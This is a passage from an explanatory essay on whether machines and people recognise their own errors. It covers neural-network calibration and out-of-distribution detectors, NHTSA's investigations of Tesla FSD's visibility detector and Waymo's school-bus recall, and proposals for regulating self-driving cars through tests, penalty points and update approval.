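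When the network receives a picture of an airplane with a sharp tail fin, *t* is 2 and *z* is 12, so it labels the airplane a cat with 99.9994 percent confidence. The airplane is less like the training pictures than any cat is, but the confidence is higher because the only other label is "dog" and the fin is even less like a floppy ear than a cat's ear is.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers often sort its *N* answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

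calibration error = Σ (*n*ₛ / *N*) · |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

where *n*ₛ is the number of answers in group *s*. Say that 600 of 1,000 answers have 95 percent confidence and 90 percent of them are right, while the other 400 have 60 percent confidence and 60 percent are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3 percentage points. If blurring the pictures cuts the two accuracies to 60 and 40 percent but leaves the confidence alone, the error rises to 29 points. Good calibration, like a good test score, is therefore a fact about one mix of cases.

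Calibration is also not enough by itself. If 5 percent of patients have pneumonia, a model that gives every patient a 5 percent chance of having it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a doctor tell which patients have it.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how calibration changes under distribution shift. They applied 16 kinds of distortion to photos, at five strengths each, and compared several methods of estimating confidence. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortion increased.

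One of these methods, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's scores by a constant chosen on familiar data. It gave good calibration on ordinary and slightly distorted photos, but much worse calibration on badly distorted ones. The airplane example suggests why, since halving the scores would reduce *z* from 12 to 6 and still leave the network 99.8 percent confident that the airplane is a cat.

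Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, did best overall. The ensembles tested had ten networks that started training from different random numbers, though five gave most of the benefit. If four networks are 99 percent confident in "cat" and a fifth is 99 percent confident in "dog", the average confidence in "cat" is only 79 percent. Averaging helps because networks trained alike tend to disagree more in unfamiliar conditions, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did on ObjectNet. But an ensemble can't flag a mistake that all its members make, such as one caused by a shortcut they share.

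These networks are old and small by current standards. Most of the methods also failed on an extreme test, in which networks trained on handwritten digits gave confident answers to pictures that were not digits.

### Do detectors answer the right question?

Other software is designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs directly. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these detectors measure something else. The table gives their main examples.

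| Signal | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Doubt about which of the known labels to give | An airplane with a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs |
| Distance from the training data | Whether the network's internal description of the input is unusual | Dogs, if the network learned only airplanes, cats and trucks |
| Disagreement among models | How far the training data leave the label open | Unfamiliar inputs on which so much training data makes the models agree |
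| An extra "none of these" label | Resemblance to the unfamiliar examples supplied in training | Hamsters, if those examples were cups and skyscrapers |

In the experiment behind the second row, the distance measure distinguished dogs from familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal descriptions of the two overlapped.

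Li and colleagues also tested 14 image networks with the alarm threshold set so that 95 percent of familiar photos passed. Methods based on confidence missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar photos on average. If 100 of 10,000 photos were unfamiliar, such a detector would flag fewer than 40 of them, along with about 495 familiar ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let even more unfamiliar photos through. *Trust Issues* (2020) reached a similarly negative conclusion about uncertainty estimates for medical data in tables.

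Larger networks are better at recognising unfamiliar images, but the improvement with size is slow. A detector using the largest network tested, which had trained on web-scale data, still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUC, even when given examples of both familiar and unfamiliar photos. Another remedy is to train a network to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar pictures, but this cut its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar ones by more than 10 percent. That loss matters because a hospital usually wants a model that can read images from a new scanner, and one that only flags them is much less useful.

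Li and colleagues ask for more than safety requires in one respect, because they count a model's low confidence about a familiar but ambiguous image as a false alarm. A doctor, who wants to know whether an answer is likely to be wrong whether or not the image is new, would welcome that warning. By either standard, a model fails if it confidently labels an airplane a cat.

### Tesla's visibility detector

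Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and brakes while a person watches the road. It relies on cameras alone, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Detecting a poor view should be easier than recognising unfamiliar conditions in general, because engineers know in advance that they must deal with fog and glare.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into this detector in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions such as glare or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one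 FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A warning that late is of little use. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, stopping takes

29 × 1.5 + 29² / (2 × 7) ≈ 104 metres

The warning would therefore have to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car reached a stationary obstacle, and earlier if the driver was looking elsewhere.

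Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had the update. The agency suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had led the company to report too few crashes, and it planned to examine six more incidents.

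Nine crashes among so many vehicles can't show how often the detector fails. That would take the number of miles FSD has driven in fog, glare and dust, and how often the detector worked there. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, the agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, though not by weather. It also asked:

- which poor-visibility conditions the system can't recognise;
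- how much time passes between the first sign of poor visibility, its detection and the warning;
- how many false alarms and misses the detector produced in testing, and how many of its training examples showed fog, glare or dust;
- why Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

The request for training examples matters because a detector that learns from data can be brittle too. If it was trained on few examples of dust, it could miss dust for the same reason the driving software has trouble with it.

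NHTSA also wanted to know what Tesla had given up to reduce unnecessary braking. On the same day, citing a low demonstrated hazard, the agency closed a separate inquiry into 695,000 Teslas that slowed unexpectedly, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If false alarms are a small hazard and misses can kill, the rule for *p* favours a more sensitive detector. But drivers who get many false warnings may start to ignore them.

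Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the warnings, the crashes and unnecessary braking.

The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* section of Tesla's manual warns that rain, snow, direct sun or fog "can significantly degrade performance" and makes drivers responsible for being ready to take over at all times. In public, Tesla has been much more confident. It said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the glare problem, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another post, quoted by NHTSA, Tesla argues from its fleet's enormous mileage that FSD can react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare". As with Waymo's record, mileage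 alone can't support a claim about rare conditions.

One way to check a camera is to compare it with a sensor that fails in different conditions. Radar still works in glare that blinds a camera, so disagreement between them is a warning, much like disagreement within an ensemble. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Musk argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than information and makes a car less safe. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed at the time. The article, which is very critical of Tesla, replies that such radar is now common. NHTSA has requested the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which may show what Tesla's engineers thought.

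A company can also keep its cars out of conditions they handle badly, so that the cars don't have to recognise them. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that, according to Musk, Tesla limits its robotaxis at night because pets are hard to see. Such limits work for darkness because it is predictable, but they can't cover conditions that nobody has thought of in advance.

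### Do people recognise their own limits?

People usually notice fog but may not slow down enough. By the braking figures above, a driver who can see 50 metres ahead can stop in time only from about 40 mph or less. One who slows from 65 to 55 mph because of the fog would still need 80 metres to stop.

Experiments disagree about whether fog makes people slow down. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, found that people in a simulator drove faster as the scene became foggier, apparently because low contrast made their speed seem lower. Pretto and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, simulated fog that hid distant objects more than near ones, as real fog does, and found that drivers overestimated their speed and slowed down. The second simulation is more realistic, so it is the better guide to real roads. But it suggests that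 drivers slow down partly because they misjudge their speed, and they may not be judging how far ahead they can see.

Doctors' confidence can be badly calibrated too. Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013), in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, gave 118 physicians four written cases to diagnose. The physicians got 55.3 percent of the easier cases right and 5.8 percent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Read as percentages, those ratings put the gap between confidence and accuracy at about 17 percentage points for the easier cases and 58 for the harder ones. Ovadia and colleagues found that networks' calibration also got worse as the pictures got harder. Four written cases are a small sample, though, and a doctor with a real patient can order tests and see whether a treatment works.

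### Who has the advantage?

In driving, people are better at recognising unfamiliar conditions when the trouble is easy to see. Deaths fall on snowy days, probably because drivers slow down and stay at home, whereas Tesla's detector failed in ordinary glare. The Tesla evidence covers only one company's cameras, and cars with lidar and radar may do better. Recognition must also lead to the right response, and a Waymo car detected floodwater but drove on.

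The advantage mostly disappears when conditions look normal or the signs are confusing. The crew of Air France 447 never recognised the stall, and the physicians were nearly as confident about the cases they almost always got wrong as about the others. In diagnosis, neither physicians' confidence nor machines' has been shown to be a reliable guide to unfamiliar cases.

A driver supervising a car can't see whether glare is impairing its cameras, even when she can see the glare herself. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits. Knowing her own limits doesn't tell a driver the car's, so she depends on the car's warning when it is least reliable.

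## Institutions built around human error

When neither the person nor the machine detects that something is wrong, rules and other people have to limit the damage. Premise 4 is that we built these safeguards for human errors, so they may miss the errors machines make. Many familiar safeguards are indeed based on a particular human weakness, and some have no good equivalent for machines.

### What familiar safeguards assume

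A graduated licence lets new drivers drive alone in stages, often with early limits on night driving and on carrying other teenagers. These limits can end at a set age or after a set time, on the assumption that new drivers' main weakness is inexperience, which fades with practice. The nearest equivalent for a machine is a limit on its operating conditions, such as California's order keeping Waymo's driverless cars off freeways. But a car with fixed software does not improve with practice, so it would make little sense for the limit to lapse after a set time, and somebody has to decide from evidence when to lift it.

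Limits on alcohol and driving hours assume that a competent driver can be temporarily impaired. Most US states set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08 percent, and federal rules let lorry drivers drive for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty. A breath test or a logbook is enough to enforce these limits, without proof that a particular person is driving badly, because alcohol and tiredness impair nearly everyone in similar ways. Dirt on a camera can impair a self-driving car, which can check its own sensors. But a single legal limit on dirt would be much harder to set, because the amount that one company's software can handle might blind another's.

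Road designers in the United States generally allow a driver 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking, and they shape bends and hilltops so that drivers can see far enough ahead. At 65 mph a car covers about 73 metres in that time. A machine that reacts in half a second covers only 15 metres, which leaves it 58 to spare. The extra distance doesn't help if the machine detects an object but misjudges it, as Uber's car in Tempe did despite having 5.6 seconds, more than twice the designers' allowance.

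Having a second radiologist read the same scan protects patients to the extent that the two readers' errors are independent. Two copies of one program would miss the same cancers, so if a program reads the scan first, the second reader has to be a person or a program with different training.

Surgical teams count sponges and instruments because people forget things. The closest software equivalent is a fixed rule that blocks an action until a condition is met, such as a rule that a self-driving car may not pull away while a school bus has its stop arm out. But that rule works only if the car recognises the stop arm, whereas a nurse can count sponges correctly even if the surgeon has misjudged the rest of the operation.

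| Safeguard | Assumed weakness | Nearest machine counterpart | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated licence | Inexperience | Limits on operating conditions | A natural date for lifting them |
| Alcohol and duty-hour limits | Temporary impairment | Sensor checks and visibility warnings | One legal limit that suits every system |
| Reaction time in road design | Slow response | Braking tests | An allowance for detecting an object but misjudging it |
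| Double reading | Independent lapses | A radiologist, or a program with different training | The benefit of a second reader, if both are copies of one program |
| Surgical counts | Forgetting | A fixed rule that blocks an action | A check that does not rely on the machine's own perception |

### The school-bus recall

Recalls are already a safeguard for machines with faulty parts. A carmaker finds a bad airbag, replaces it in every affected car and reports how many cars it has repaired. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how well recalls work when the fault is instead in how a car drives.

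In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too soon. In recall report 25E084, which NHTSA published that December, Waymo attributed the problem to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus and signal it to move.

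The first event that Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a software update in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It decided on a recall after that, on 2 December, and filed it on 10 December, reporting 12 citations and no collisions. Complete installation would nearly prove that a faulty airbag had been fixed, but it doesn't show that a software update worked.

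Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asked whether the fault was old or new. Waymo should have noticed an old fault sooner. If the fault was new, the company's earlier miles were driven by different software and were a poor guide to how its cars would treat school buses that autumn. Waymo's account implies that it was new. Slight doubt remains because Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations "since May 2025" (Education Week, 2026), a period that starts before the August release, though all nine may have come after it.

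### Did the repair work?

On 20 November 2025 the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one case a student was still in the road. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports that five of the 19 incidents happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of those five cars may not have had the update. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, says all 19 incidents happened after the update, which contradicts the district's letter.

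The violations continued, however. The district had counted 24 by 20 January, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That was five more in two months, but schools were closed for about three of those weeks. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, we would expect seven or eight in the remaining time, so the difference could easily be chance.

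One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It then asked the assistant, who was in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. The car had behaved better than the drivers around it until a person Waymo employed as a safeguard gave it the wrong answer, which no change to how the car ranks priority vehicles would have prevented.

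On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query can lead to a new recall, but NHTSA has not found that the repair failed.

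Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that "most" is hard to interpret without the total, which NHTSA is keeping confidential. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 30 afterwards. If the 30 were spread over the 36 or so school weeks up to November 2026, the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.8. If NHTSA's count stopped in January, when Waymo's answers to its first questions were due, the 30 happened in about six school weeks and the rate rose to 5. In both cases, 60 percent of the incidents came after the repair. Waymo's fleet also changed size over the period.

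Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is decent evidence of improvement in Austin. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and the opening of the query, and at the first autumn's rate Austin alone would have had about 30 violations. The reply is weak evidence about cities without cameras, because a car is cited only if someone catches the violation. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on witnesses. Even in Austin, citations may undercount violations, since NHTSA's summary lists eight citations there, fewer than half of the violations the district had documented.

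Sources also disagree about whether Waymo's cars were ever worse than people at this. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes the November update made them better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of violations, according to School Bus Fleet, but they also do nearly all the driving. With 24 violations out of a hypothetical total of 3,000, Waymo's cars would have done worse than people if they made up less than 0.8 percent of the traffic that met stopped buses, but neither side has published that share.

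### Complete logs and shared repairs

One objection is that machines allow better institutions than people do. A driver who passes a school bus may not remember it, or may lie about it, whereas a driverless car records what its sensors detected and what its software did. Engineers can replay the recording, change the software and see whether the car now stays stopped. Waymo found the cause of the September failures within about six weeks and then updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days. A fine corrects one driver at a time, although Koopman reports that only 2 percent of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend.

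These are real advantages, and the school-bus case supports part of the objection. But one kind of violation can have several causes, and a repair may fix only one of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of illegal passes come from the priority-vehicle fault, 25 percent from failing to recognise the bus and 15 percent from remote assistants' mistakes. A perfect repair of the priority-vehicle fault would leave 40 percent of the illegal passes. If the fleet then grew to two and a half times its size, there would be as many as before. Similarly, in the construction-zone recalls, cars entered closed lanes again after an update meant to stop them.

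Replaying a failure has limits too, because the other road users in a recording can't react to what the car does. If new software makes the car behave differently, engineers have to simulate how everyone else would have responded, and the simulation may be wrong. The fault also reached every car through the same channel as the repair.

Complete logs are also of little use to a regulator who doesn't know what to ask for. In October 2025, NHTSA opened its first investigation into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses because of a media report about one car in Atlanta. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the agency inferred from the fleet's mileage that other incidents had probably occurred. It then asked Waymo for the details. American crash-reporting rules would not have revealed the problem, because the cars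 didn't hit anyone. The best public record came from cameras that a school district had put on its buses to catch human drivers.

### Driving tests and penalty points for machines

Several engineers want self-driving cars to pass a test before release. Henry Liu's test, described in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024), would check whether a car can turn left across traffic without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and yield to a small pedestrian. Koopman suggests federal tests of how cars handle school buses, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He grants that passing would not prove a car safe, but says the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and make it easier to order a recall if a car later broke the same rules.

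In *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test*, Saripalli proposes something closer to a drug trial. People and cars would face the same scenarios many times, and a car would pass if it did at least as well as the people. He would test software updates the same way. His scenarios include temporary construction zones and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights. Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones and officers directing traffic in 2026, years after he drew up the list, so at least some edge cases are easy to anticipate.

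A test for a machine can be far longer than one for a teenager. If a car handles 300 varied encounters with stopped school buses without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 percent of such encounters, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

As with any test score, this holds only for encounters like those in the test. The cars did stop in the August 2025 fault, so a test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed it.

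For machines that have already passed their tests, Koopman suggests something like the penalty points that can lead to people losing their licences. He argues that a person who had illegally driven past school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo faced no discernible consequence from state regulators. Ordinary fines for Waymo would have been small, at $300 a ticket, or $5,700 for all 19 violations in the district's letter.

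But points are hard to transfer to a fleet. Suppose a person loses their licence after three serious violations in 15,000 miles. A fleet that drives 15 million miles would reach the same rate only after 3,000 violations, and nobody would wait for that many. If the limit stayed at three regardless of mileage, every large fleet would soon lose its licence, even one that drove far better than people. Points work for people because repeated violations reveal a bad habit in one driver. For software, a more useful trigger might be the same kind of violation recurring after the company has said it fixed the fault. That would have applied to Waymo's cars in January 2026, although the company could have argued that the remote assistant's mistake was a separate fault.

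A regulator could limit a suspension to the conditions where violations happen. Austin's school district asked for roughly this when it demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district could not enforce this, and Waymo declined because it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

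### Rules on updates and monitoring

A person's driving licence can last for decades, however much the person changes. Regulators have begun to treat software differently, most explicitly in medicine. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve some changes to a medical device in advance. The developer submits a plan describing the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass and the risks involved. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the developer can release versions that comply with it without a new application.

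The plan has to specify what each version is compared with. If a chest X-ray model may lose up to 0.01 in AUC relative to the previous version, ten updates could lose 0.10, as much as many radiology algorithms have lost when used at a new hospital. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. Averages can also hide new faults. Waymo's August release may well have predicted most road users better than the version before it, so the release could have passed a plan that measured only overall prediction accuracy.

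The United States has no comparable approval for vehicles. Krisher reported in 2024 that no federal regulations specifically covered self-driving cars and that only a few states had their own. Companies certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards through investigations and recalls. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the agency was still outlining possible chapters of a document on automated driving in October 2026, including chapters on remote assistance, work zones and monitoring after release.

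Britain has chosen to authorise automated vehicles before they go into use. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government says it aims to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

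The European Union approves types of fully automated vehicle under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), with a limit of 1,500 registrations per type each year. Whatever its purpose, the limit suits machines well because it restricts how many cars can share one fault. An EU text carried by Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, now proposes lifting the limit, starting with cars that park themselves.

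In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Companies must have an audited safety management system, record safety data in each vehicle, and monitor and report on how their vehicles perform after release. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Companies must also present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The drafts relied more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That makes sense if nobody can list every situation in advance, but the outcome then depends on how critically the authorities read the company's argument.

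According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN system treats a retrained model as a new version, which the company must validate and assess again before sending it to cars. No equivalent rule requires human drivers to be retested after, for example, a winter without snow.

The rules are not yet in force everywhere. UN News expected them to take effect within about a month, but the United Nations notice (2026) gives countries six months to object to one of the two versions, which fits the January 2027 date in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries that adopt the version open to objection will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the other version, which lacks this mutual recognition, and they still have to write it into their own law.

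### How long should machines face stricter standards?

If existing safeguards catch fewer machine errors than human ones, a machine has to make fewer errors to be equally safe:

uncaught errors = error rate × share of errors that safeguards miss

Suppose that people make errors in 1 percent of cases and safeguards miss a tenth of those errors, so errors get through in 0.1 percent of cases. A machine errs in only 0.5 percent of cases, but the safeguards miss half of its errors, so errors get through in 0.25 percent. To match people, the machine would have to err in only 0.2 percent of cases. If better safeguards missed only a fifth of its errors, it would match people at its present rate of 0.5 percent. On this reasoning, the stricter standard for machines should ease as the safeguards improve, without anyone having to decide that machines deserve more trust.

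History also suggests that the human advantage here is temporary. Britain began licensing drivers in 1904, but it did not make new drivers take a test until 1935 or set a blood-alcohol limit until 1967. People drove for decades without the institutions that now make a licence reassuring. The equivalent institutions for machines are newer, and it would be odd to hold that against machines forever, but we also need not repeat the deaths of those early decades.

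Unlike human drivers, thousands of cars can acquire the same fault on the same day from a single update, and this will remain true as long as they share software. This justifies a permanent precaution, such as releasing each update to a few cars first. In a fleet of 4,000 cars, a new fault that causes one violation per 2,000 car-days of driving would cause about 14 violations in the first week if every car received the update at once. A trial on 200 cars would cause 0.7 violations a week on average, with about an even chance of revealing the fault within one week and a 94 percent chance within four. The precaution delays each update by a few weeks and doesn't require machines to be safer than people overall.

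Stricter standards also have drawbacks. A reader commenting on Koopman's article asked whether to accept cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many more deaths and injuries overall. When a rule keeps such a car off the road, a person usually drives instead. This is a good argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against restricting a machine only in the conditions where it has done badly.

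Such restrictions need an end condition that a machine could meet. Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stay away during school hours until it could "guarantee" that its cars would obey the law. No driver can guarantee that, so the restriction might never have ended. The district could instead have asked for a lower rate of illegal passes than local drivers have, measured by the cameras already on its buses.
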